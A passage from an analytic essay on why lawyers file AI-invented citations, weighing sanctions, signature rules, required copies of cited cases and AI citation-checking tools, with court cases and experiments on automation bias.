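The last two rows describe a lawyer who thinks the draft is almost certainly fine. Correcting that lawyer's estimate of the risk from 1% to 20% increases the value of the existence check as much as multiplying the penalty by twenty. The median penalty in Vaquill's count of lawyer cases was $3,000, which is enough to make the check worthwhile for a lawyer who estimates the risk correctly, but much too little for one who puts it at 1%.

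Under this model, sanctions will also probably become less effective as AI improves. If a better tool cuts the chance of an invented case in the brief from 20% to 2%, the loss needed to justify checking that the cases exist rises from $2,000 to $20,000, even for a lawyer who knows the tool's error rate.

Many lawyers check AI output because it is their duty or because they want to win, without ever making this calculation. The model applies to the others, whose behavior penalties are meant to change.

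### Sanctions as news

A lawyer who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a case sees no risk of filing one, so a larger penalty gives them no more reason to check. Schwartz would have had no reason to look for an invented case in March 2023 even if the fine had been a million dollars. Sanctions can change such a lawyer's behavior only by informing them, through press coverage or a training course, that invented cases exist. The size of the penalty matters mainly because larger penalties attract more press coverage.

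*Mata* probably alerted more lawyers to the risk than any later case, though the fine was only $5,000. Each new report reaches fewer lawyers who don't already know, so ignorance is the cause that sanctions can reduce most easily, but also the one where the least remains to be fixed.

The lesson can also be too narrow. A lawyer who learns from the news that ChatGPT invents citations may raise p for ChatGPT but leave it near zero for a legal research product or a transcript summary. The Alabama lawyer who used Ghostwriter Legal said he distrusted ChatGPT but had not expected the same faults elsewhere. Most orders don't name the tool. To correct trust in legal research products, an order has to name the product and describe the error, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Farris*.

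A lawyer using a legal research product may be right to assume a low p when checking that a case exists, but wrong to assume it when checking that the case supports the argument. A sanctions order about invented cases won't correct that mistake.

Manasco ordered the three lawyers to send her ruling to the judges and opponents in their other cases. This gave the people best placed to check these lawyers' filings a reason to look closely, which raises d for those lawyers in particular.

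### Raising the price

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By December a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for a lack of candour, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations. Pfefferkorn told the reporter it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers to really pay attention.

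Under the model, a guaranteed loss of $15,500 after detection would still not justify the support check at the assumed odds. A guaranteed loss of $59,500 would, and it would justify even the existence check for a lawyer who put the chance of an error at 1%. But L is the loss a lawyer expects on average, and one $59,500 award among many $1,000 fines raises that average only a little.

The Illinois award also shows how a penalty can raise both the loss from being caught and the chance of being caught. Bloomberg Government reports that the largest sums come from cases where opposing lawyers ask the court to repay the time they spent on the fake citations. Lawyers who expect repayment have more reason to read the other side's cases, whereas a fine paid to the court gives them no such reason. If the prospect of repayment raised the chance of detecting a misdescribed authority from 20% to 40%,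 the loss needed to justify the support check would fall from $20,000 to $10,000.

A sanction can lead to losses that don't appear in the order. T. Michael Morgan paid $1,000 in *Wadsworth* for signing motions he had not seen. AEI reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in another case because of it. Such refusals can cost a lawyer with a national practice far more than $1,000, but they deter only lawyers who know about them, and most coverage focuses on the fine.

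The size of the sanction should matter most to a lawyer who knows the risk and is short of time. A large enough sanction can lead that lawyer to start earlier, ask for an extension or cite fewer cases. But it can't give the lawyer more time. A public defender with hundreds of clients who reads every case cited in one brief has less time to defend the others. The threat of sanctions could also discourage lawyers from using AI at all, as Artigliere and Hamilton worry.

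A small penalty should be enough to make lawyers who bill by the hour check AI output, because the client pays for the four hours of reading. If they still skip the reading, a larger fine is unlikely to help.

### Making signers and firms answerable

When several people share a filing, the size of the penalty matters less than who expects to pay it. Suppose three lawyers work on the 20-authority brief and would split a $5,000 loss equally. Their combined expected loss is $500, which justifies a $200 existence check. But each lawyer's own expected loss is only 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,667, or about $167, so none has a reason to do the check. If the court would charge each lawyer the full $5,000, all three would have a reason to do it.

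In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Manasco held that Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford had all acted in a way tantamount to bad faith. Cranford had told her that he did not typically check citations his supervisors added. Lunsford had said that in his group, whoever adds an authority is expected to make sure it is accurate. The best argument for this part of the ruling, which Artigliere and Hamilton like least, is that if she had punished only Reeves, as he asked, everyone else in a similar arrangement could have carried on as before.

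That finding is open to doubt. Cranford and Lunsford relied on a trusted colleague's work without checking it, as many lawyers do, and the law distinguishes bad faith from carelessness. Manasco needed the finding because Rule 11, which sets an objective standard and doesn't require bad faith, excludes discovery motions. She had to rely instead on the court's inherent powers, which require bad faith or its equivalent.

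The gap also affected the firm, because Rule 11 would have made it share responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Since the rule did not apply, Manasco looked at Butler Snow's own conduct and released the firm. It had warned its lawyers early, required written permission to use AI for research, and paid for a large outside investigation. Rewarding such efforts encourages other firms to copy them. But firms may copy the warning email, which had not worked, more than a step that might have worked, which is confirming every citation before filing. Butler Snow said it would adopt a procedure for this only after the scandal.

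A firm can set aside time for checking and let juniors question a partner's citations, which an associate who fears sanctions can't do alone. If courts fined firms that couldn't produce a record of checking the brief in question, a general policy on checking would no longer protect them.

Making signers responsible for a filing doesn't change how likely they think it is to contain a fake case. A lawyer who would pay the full $5,000, but sees only a 1% chance that a trusted partner has added a fake case, faces an expected loss of $50. Reading the *Lacey* and *Johnson* orders can correct that belief, because they show that several good lawyers at once may each have left the check to another. That lesson is more useful to a signing lawyer than the sanction amounts.

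### Taking lawyers out of practice

Removing a lawyer protects a court whether or not the lawyer's beliefs or habits change. Disqualification removes the lawyer from one case, and suspension from many. Mike Sethi, the immigration lawyer who blamed typing errors in *LNU v. Blanche*, was first suspended from practising before the Ninth Circuit for six months. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Sethi* (2026) then suspended him for the same six months from practising before the immigration courts, the Board and the Department of Homeland Security. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, over four invented cases and other misconduct. As Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports, she already owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so another fine would hardly have mattered.

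Suspension costs enough to change the model's result if lawyers think it likely. Suppose six months without work costs a lawyer $100,000, and one in twenty lawyers who get caught is suspended while the rest lose $5,000. The average loss is then $9,750, almost double the $5,000 used earlier but still less than half of what would justify the support check.

Courts have also tended to reserve suspension for lawyers who lied. Sethi made false statements about using AI, and Wilson was dishonest about the invented cases. Law360's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Birmingham, Alabama, barred a lawyer from practising in the district after finding that he had misused AI and destroyed the evidence. A lawyer who plans to confess if caught can reasonably expect to avoid suspension. The harshest penalties therefore give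 lawyers more reason to be honest after a false citation than to prevent one. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, unusually, Manasco removed lawyers who had admitted the error within days.

Removing lawyers is also limited because it comes after the damage. If most false citations come from lawyers who have never been in trouble for one, suspending those already caught will not reduce the total much unless it deters the others.

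### Rewards and accountability in experiments

In the model, a lawyer with automation bias knows that p is 20% but acts as if it were 1%. Researchers have tested whether higher stakes make people with this bias more careful.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. They call adopting the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their third experiment, with 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. The others got neither money nor feedback.

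| Measure | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Rewarded participants rejected bad advice twice as often and good advice less often, so they were judging the answers better, not just more suspicious of AI. When the chatbot was wrong, they still accepted its answer more than half the time and did only slightly better than unrewarded participants who had no chatbot.

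Participants in the experiment found out within seconds whether they were right, while a lawyer who files an unchecked brief usually hears nothing. In the model, feedback corrects p and a reward raises L. Shaw and Nave tested feedback and rewards only together, so the improvement may be due more to the feedback, which sanctions don't provide until it is too late.

In another way it was harsher, because 20 cents is a much weaker incentive than keeping a law licence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People who received wrong AI advice became less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, and modest payments for accuracy reduced the effect without removing it. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether larger stakes or a threat to reputation would do more. For a lawyer, the equivalent of saying "I don't know" would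 be leaving an unfamiliar case out of the brief.

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure. Across their experiments, people whose chatbot was wrong overrode it and reached the right answer about 18% of the time under ordinary conditions. Rewards and feedback raised this to 37%, and a 30-second limit cut it to 6%. No group had both the incentives and the time limit, so these figures can't show which would have the stronger effect on a lawyer facing a deadline and the threat of a sanction together.

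Accountability can raise the stakes without money. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their simulated flight task and told participants that they would have to answer for different parts of their performance. People accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. Courts hold lawyers accountable for accuracy only if someone notices an error, while clients and partners ask about the deadline every time.

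Later work gives some support to this result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those using the 60% aid made more identification errors than those using the 80% aid, unless they were held accountable.

An earlier experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Lawyers are more like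 the pilots than the undergraduates. They already have a licence to lose and a duty to check, so another reminder that they are accountable may add little.

### An apology with two more fake cases

Alabama lawyer Perry Hall had more reason to check than any participant in these experiments. He was representing two family members in a dispute involving two trusts, *Ibach v. Stewart*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 2026. In a footnote, he apologised for citing invented cases, promised not to do it again, and then cited two more. Justice Greg Cook found this hard to imagine unless Hall had perhaps used AI to write the apology, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*.

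The court made Hall pay $17,200 of his opponent's fees and double the costs of the appeal. It also barred him from filing anything else there unless another lawyer in good standing also signs it, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026).

The model doesn't explain why Hall skipped the check. Looking up two citations takes about four minutes, or $20 of a lawyer's time. Because his opponent and the judges were already alert to false citations, the chance of detection (d) was close to 100%. Even if Hall had thought there was only a 1% chance of an error, the expected loss from the $17,200 alone was $172. Skipping the check would have been rational only if he put the chance of an error at about one in a thousand or less, just after learning that his earlier citations were invented. It is more likely that he never weighed the risk, and a higher penalty does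 little to change the behavior of a lawyer who doesn't weigh it.

Scientific American reports that, besides Hall, at least one other lawyer was sanctioned in the same week for continuing to file invented material after a warning. In the spring of 2026 Judge Manasco herself decided *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, which ended in $47,000 in sanctions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) reports that she found the lawyer, Joshua Watkins, had intentionally misled the court on several occasions.

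These cases show that warnings and sanctions fail with some lawyers. They don't show what share, because a lawyer who reads about *Johnson v. Dunn* and checks every citation as a result doesn't appear in any database.

### What the plateau leaves open

Manasco's argument that fines can't be working because there are so many cases has the same problem. By late December 2025 Charlotin had counted about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government. Cases multiplied while judges were fining lawyers, but lawyers were also adopting AI quickly, so there might have been many more cases without the fines.

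It would be just as hasty to credit sanctions for the plateau of around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in 2026. The number of decisions depends on several things at once:

Decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an uncorrected error × share of those that a court catches and writes about

Nobody knows any of the three numbers on the right. With invented figures, very different situations produce the same plateau.

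| Situation | AI-assisted filings in a quarter | Share with an uncorrected error | Share caught and written about | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| Use of AI doubles and errors become rarer | 200,000 | 1% | 20% | 400 |
| Errors become commoner and harder to spot | 100,000 | 4% | 10% | 400 |

The third situation is a real possibility if filings now contain fewer invented cases and more misdescriptions of real authorities, which courts are less likely to notice. Even the second wouldn't prove that sanctions had worked, because errors would also become rarer if AI models improved and lawyers checked as little as before. Charlotin's explanation for the later decline is close to this.

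Successful enforcement could raise the count. If fee awards lead opponents to read more of each other's citations, courts will catch more errors even as lawyers make fewer. The count also depends on Charlotin keeping up the database, which he told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 was "starting to feel a bit too much". Recent quarters may look low partly because he hasn't yet found all their decisions. More than half of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who can't be suspended from practice.

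Artigliere and Hamilton ask whether the number of cases is so shocking when American courts receive millions of filings a year. That comparison is fair for judging how much harm the errors do, but it can't be used to estimate how often lawyers check AI output, because most of those filings may involve no AI.

The failure rate at Butler Snow depends on which filings are counted. After the hearing in *Johnson v. Dunn*, 28 lawyers from an outside firm, Morgan Lewis, checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers involved and their colleagues, going back to April 2023. They found no other invented cases and no real cases cited for unrelated points. The two motions with invented cases were therefore about 0.6% of roughly 330 filings. But according to the lawyers' sworn statements, those two motions were the only filings for which any of them had taken citations from a public chatbot,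 which makes the failure rate for such filings 100%.

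## Measures that do not rely on the threat of punishment

When a lawyer is sure that every citation is real, only measures that don't depend on the lawyer's view of the risk can work. A court could refuse any brief filed without copies of the cited cases, or use software to look up each citation. The opposing lawyer can also find a fake case when reading the brief.

### What the signature promises

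Most courts and legislatures have started with a weaker measure, changing what a lawyer promises by signing a filing. Three large states have adopted or proposed such rules since May 2026.

| State | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The signer represents that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| California | A filing may not contain a citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified" | Became law on 30 September 2026 and should take effect on 1 January 2027 |
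| Texas | The signer represents that they "verified its accuracy", including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | A proposal from June 2026, which the court expected to take effect on 1 October |

In October, Demir still described the Texas rule as a proposal, though it may have changed since. Other courts are taking similar steps. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges now require independent verification of AI-produced citations. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the 10th Circuit now requires human review of filings that use AI, a tactic the Fifth Circuit considered and dropped.

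These rules mainly address ignorance and delegation. Lawyers can learn from them that checking is expected, and a signer will find it harder to argue that checking was a colleague's job. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), its rule also replaced varying local AI requirements, which Florida's lower courts may no longer impose. A Florida signer vouches for the document's good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the promise about authorities has no such limit, so a lawyer who honestly relied on a junior would still break it. But the rule doesn't define "accurately cited", so a lawyer could argue that it covers the name, volume and page but not what the case says.

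Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would vouch that they had checked their citations, so a lawyer who signed without checking would make a false statement even if every citation were correct. In appeals, the promise would also cover citations of the trial record, and so would apply to invented witnesses like Stephen Aarons's. The court says the rule does not govern disputes about how to interpret real authorities, which gives a lawyer accused of misdescribing a case an obvious defence.

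California's legislators weakened their rule before passing it. An earlier version, quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), required the responsible attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), drops "read and", so a lawyer might argue that looking up a case without reading it is enough. An attorney must still verify the citations, which would rule out relying on a paralegal, as Tae Sture did in Indiana.

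The California rule has two other gaps. It does not apply to discovery motions, the kind that Butler Snow's lawyers filed in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Lawyers can also avoid a sanction under it by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days, even when a judge has found the problem.

A separate part of the same law requires lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI on a document. This could alert a judge or a reviewing partner, but if nearly every filing carries the disclosure, it won't help them decide which to check. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a broader duty to the ethics rules, requiring lawyers to ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". Public comment closed in August, and Demir reported in October that the bar had not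 yet adopted the amendments.

A lawyer can make any of these promises without opening a single case. Rule 11 already treats a signature as a promise of reasonable inquiry, and Morgan and Goody signed under it in *Wadsworth* without seeing the motions. More specific wording may remind some lawyers to check, but it can't prove that they checked.

### Making the lawyer open the case

Unlike a certificate, an order to attach or link every cited case would force lawyers to check that each case exists, because they can't download a decision that doesn't. Judges in the cases described earlier made this demand only after they became suspicious. Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions in *Mata*, and the Sixth Circuit asked for copies from Westlaw or Lexis in *Farris*. If courts required the cases with every brief, lawyers would discover any fabricated ones before filing.

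This would address several causes. Schwartz would have had to look for *Varghese* regardless of what he thought ChatGPT was. In *Lacey*, someone at one of the two firms would have had to look for the invented cases from Copeland's outline, even though each lawyer assumed that another had checked them. Perry Hall would have had to look for the two fake cases that followed his apology.

The copies must come from a source the court trusts, because AI can fabricate them, as ChatGPT did with the excerpts LoDuca attached to his affidavit. Lawyers can also attach cases without reading them. Chinweze attached eight real decisions, none of which supported his points.

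Courts could deal with this by requiring lawyers to mark the passages they rely on, as the Sixth Circuit did when it ordered two lawyers to highlight their quotations. Lawyers can't highlight words that aren't in the opinion, so this requirement would have exposed the 16 fabricated quotations in *Fletcher*. When a brief paraphrases a case, a careless lawyer could mark an irrelevant paragraph, but a judge or opponent would need to read only that paragraph to notice. In the earlier model, which put the chance of detection at 20%, reading 20 authorities was worthwhile only if being caught would cost the lawyer at least $20,000. If marked passages raised that chance to 60%, the threshold would fall to about $6,700.

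A milder version is for courts to ignore citations that don't point to a specific page. Liu and colleagues describe a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer in 2024 it would do this. The lawyer then gains nothing from a vague citation. But a chatbot can invent a page number as easily as a case name, so a page number is much weaker evidence of checking than a marked copy.

The case for requiring lawyers to attach or link authorities rests more on examples like these than on measurements of what such orders achieve. Complying with these orders also takes time. The Michigan lawyers who lost their internet connection were already struggling with 1,500 pages of exhibits that night, and the longest brief in Liu et al.'s collection had more than 1,000 citations. Lawyers will probably use software to fetch and highlight the cases, so the court would know that the cases and quotations are real,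 but not whether any lawyer had read them.

### A test for citation-checking software

Software could also do the checking, which would help most when lawyers lack time. Liu and her co-authors built a test for such software, LePhantomCite (short for Legal Phantom Citation). They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. For example, they created misquotations by replacing one or two words in a real quotation with synonyms. They also added 300 statements by language models about what a case decided. When they checked these by hand against Westlaw, only 42 were correct.

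The researchers tested several AI agents, which could search a legal database and the web, on 390 of these items. An agent running GPT-5 found the most errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, found fewer errors but raised far fewer false alarms. The first two rows of the table show the researchers' results. The other rows are rough estimates for a brief with 20 citations, one of them false. They assume that each flag concerns one citation and that the lawyer spends 14 minutes on each.

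| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were right | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Flags in the brief | About 8 | About 2 |
| Time to check only the flagged citations | About 2 hours | About 26 minutes |
| Chance of missing the false citation | 16% | 37% |

Checking everything by hand would take 4 hours 40 minutes, so either agent would save a lot of time. But most of the flags would be false alarms, even from Claude Code. About one in four citations in LePhantomCite contains an error, compared with one in twenty in this brief, and the rarer errors are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong.

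Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. With them, it found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, the kind of error that now worries judges most, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so current checkers are probably better, but the databases are also part of the problem.

### Cases behind a paywall

American court decisions are public, but no free service has all of them. The agents used CourtListener, a free non-profit database, which couldn't match 132 of the correct citations in the test. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false. One running GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others through other searches. Schwartz made the opposite mistake when he assumed that *Varghese*, a fake case, was real but hard to get.

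About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, which is why every agent did badly on citations with wrong page numbers.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) therefore recommends free public access to all opinions in their official form. This would help lawyers who can't afford Westlaw, and it would make it fairer to order people representing themselves to attach every case they cite. Canada comes closer to this with CanLII, a free database of court decisions from the whole country. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search there. But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a free automated checker couldn't use it.

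Legal database companies also have to keep fake cases out. Judges quote fake cases in sanctions orders, and Westlaw and Lexis have sometimes linked a fake case to the real one that shares its citation. Someone who clicked the link might take it as proof that the fake case exists. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis is changing its system to prevent such links.

The researchers also suggest that courts screen filings when they arrive, or before. This would reach lawyers who would never run a checker themselves. False alarms are the main difficulty. If a court received 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 1% of the citations were false, then at the rates estimated above Claude Code would flag about 126 of the 200 false citations and about 1,270 correct ones. Clerks would get about ten false alarms for every false citation it caught. A court could reduce the false alarms by screening only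 for cases that don't exist, using a complete database.

### Requiring two models to agree

Another way to build a checker is to ask two different models the same question and send any disagreement to a person. Demir tested this with the court passages described earlier. When the right description of a cited case was missing from the options in those passages, six text-generating models still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time.

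For the second opinion, Demir used a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious decision model, Jev, chose a wrong option in 30% of the passages where no option was right. Its caution also led it to reject every option in 26% of the passages where one was right.

Demir then paired Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with Perplexity's pplx-decider and accepted an answer only if both gave it.

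| Share of 3,720 passages | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Sent to a person although the right answer was there | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The second model in Demir's arrangement added about 1% to the cost. It helps because passages that cause errors in one model often don't cause them in another. When the models disagree, the answer is held until a person has looked at it. Amir Mostafavi also used several AI tools in *Noland*, but his tools could repeat or add to each other's fabrications.

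Per 100 passages, the pair avoids 9 wrong answers but requires 9.7 extra reviews. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review, and in court it is usually far worse. Demir found that if a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person. Wrong citations then fall to about 2% or less, but the lawyer still has a lot to read.

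The test was also simpler than real checking. The models chose from a short list of possible answers and received only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself. Demir concludes that such a system can direct lawyers to the most likely errors but can't replace their duty to read.

### Would lawyers trust the checker too much?

Pilots in the early automation experiments tended to miss problems that the machine didn't flag, and lawyers may likewise miss errors that a citation checker doesn't flag. Ellis said he had suspected that Lexis+ AI failed to catch errors in his brief.

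The harm from trusting checking software too much depends on what lawyers did before they had it. Suppose half of all lawyers read their cases and miss 5% of false citations, while the other half read nothing and miss all of them. About 53% of false citations would then reach the court. If every lawyer stopped reading and relied on a checker that finds 84% of errors, 16% would reach the court. The careful lawyers would miss more than before, but courts would receive far fewer false citations overall. Careful lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reading, but the risk of too much trust is a poor reason to withhold the software from lawyers who never open the cases.

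This assumes that lawyers check every flag. In the brief with 20 citations, about nine in ten of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be false alarms, and a lawyer who has dismissed seven of them may dismiss the eighth without checking it.

A missing flag can also mislead, because a lawyer who sees no warning could easily conclude that a citation has passed when the checker has not verified it. Liu and her co-authors examined every non-existent case, mismatched name and misquotation that the GPT-5 agent missed. In 36.7% of these misses, the agent reached its 30-step limit before verifying the citation. Another 30.6% came from failures such as stopping before it had checked every citation. A checker would be safer if it marked each citation as confirmed, doubtful or unchecked, and showed the relevant passage beside the sentence in the brief.

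### The opposing lawyer as a second checker

Opposing lawyers can find fake cases without new technology. They have to answer the other side's arguments anyway, and exposing a false citation helps their client. Lawyers at Boies Schiller found Sullivan & Cromwell's errors this way. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* (2026) describes judges who now expect this kind of check.

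The clearest example is a California dispute over a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody, and a lawyer for his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, refused in a letter that cited two fake cases. His lawyer replied without questioning them, then drafted a proposed order that cited both as real. The trial judge adopted it.

On appeal, Torres Campos argued that the judge was wrong to rely on fake cases. The appeals court agreed in March 2026, but held that he had forfeited the argument because his lawyer had never objected and had included the cases in the proposed order. The decision gives lawyers a strong reason to check what their opponents cite, but it is hard on the client, who forfeited a sound argument about cases the other side had introduced.

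The court in *Noland* refused to award legal fees to Mostafavi's opponents, partly because they had not told the court about the fabricated quotations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court said lawyers must do at least a "basic cite-check" of the cases the other side cites, but it did not sanction the lawyer who had failed to do one.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers for not checking the other side's brief when their own filings are accurate. Rule 11 does not require them to vouch for that brief, and their clients would have to pay for the checking. April Dawson, an associate law dean who tracks these decisions, replies that lawyers already owe their clients a careful reading of the cases an opponent relies on. Her argument is persuasive for any case that matters to the outcome, but less so for a minor citation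 that nobody disputes.

An opponent may also be short of time or trust AI too much. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the lawyers on both sides filed invented citations. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the Mississippi city, which he said had underpaid him. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) reports that Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, used AI to draft a filing, while Kathryn Young Williams, who represented the city, used her firm's AI tool for research. Williams was a partner at the firm, which required lawyers to verify the tool's output independently. The judge found that she knew the tool wasn't designed to produce Mississippi case law.

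Both women came from other states and worked with local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton. The local lawyers said they did not use AI in their own practices. Ridgeway signed without checking the authorities, and McClinton let Williams sign for him. The judge called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp", in a ruling quoted in 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*.

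For each side's filings, the drafter, the local lawyer and the opponent could have looked up the cases, but it was Judge Sharion Aycock who raised the problem, in an order to show cause in December 2025. Both sides corrected their citations before the hearing in January. In June she removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years.

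## What the lawyers' failures show about human oversight of AI

Many plans for using AI safely rely on a person to catch its errors before they do harm. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) recommends combining human oversight with technical checkpoints, and calls AI errors a challenge that legal professionals are "uniquely equipped to address". The paper is based on 17 interviews, nine of them with judges and judicial officers. Thomson Reuters has an interest in this view because it sells AI tools to lawyers, but European law also relies on human oversight for AI used in fields such as hiring and lending.

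### Why law should be an easy case

A lawyer reviewing a brief has professional training, a licence to lose and usually days to do the work. Williams points out that lawyers, unlike airline pilots, can examine a tool's output before relying on it. Once the brief is filed, the opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, and then a judge reads it.

A bank employee who approves loans on an AI system's advice may have none of these advantages. They can't look up the right answer in a database, the applicant may never learn that the bank used AI, and the employee is unlikely to face personal consequences for a mistake. The argument is that if lawyers skip checks under much better conditions, other people will probably skip them more often.

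Scientific peer review gives this some support. Reviewers are experts, but nobody fines them for missing a fake reference, and they missed the fabricated citations in the conference papers that Cao cites. But nobody knows how often lawyers miss fake references, so the comparison doesn't show that lawyers do better.

The argument also overlooks ways in which law discourages checking. Reading the cases takes hours, and a lawyer who skips it usually hears nothing about it. A programmer who accepts bad code from an AI system may find out within minutes, when the program crashes. People in some jobs without law's penalties could therefore still learn to check, because their mistakes show up quickly.

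### The case that the system is working

Scientific American notes that lawyers' errors are comparatively easy to track because court proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims. If a bank misses an AI error, outsiders may never hear of it. Lawyers may look careless mainly because their mistakes are easier to see.

The number of filings that lawyers checked properly is unknown, but it could be very large. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which AI text flagged by detection software rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and a complaint usually cites fewer cases than a brief. Still, if AI use has grown similarly in other filings, the roughly 2,000 matters in Charlotin's database could be a tiny share of all filings prepared with AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that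 it does not systematically track such incidents, so there is no official American count to compare with the database.

Most entries in the database also show oversight working, because an opponent or a judge caught the error. If signing lawyers caught 90% of false citations, opponents caught half of the rest, and judges caught half of what remained, only 2.5% would end up in a judgment. In *Lacey*, the special master found the invented cases before he ruled.

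This is a good reply to the claim that human oversight has failed in law. But much of the credit goes to opponents and judges, who had to do checks that the signing lawyer should have done. Many organisations that use AI have only the first reviewer. With only that reviewer, 10% of the errors in the example would get through, four times as many as with the later checks. The court record is therefore better evidence against relying on one reviewer than against human review in general.

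### When judges' own orders contained the errors

In 2025 two federal judges had to withdraw their own orders. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out several errors in the opinion, including misattributed quotations. Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August that reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

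Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The appeals court found that his order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

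Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy he had communicated only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both said, in nearly identical words, that their drafts normally went through several levels of review and that an early draft had been posted by mistake.

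If so, the errors got through because nobody reviewed the drafts. But this can't fully explain what happened in Mississippi, where the state's lawyers reported errors two days after the order and Wingate replaced it. The replacement still cited a nonexistent appeals court decision, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. The lawyers in *Lacey* had made a similar mistake when they fixed only the two citations the special master had asked about.

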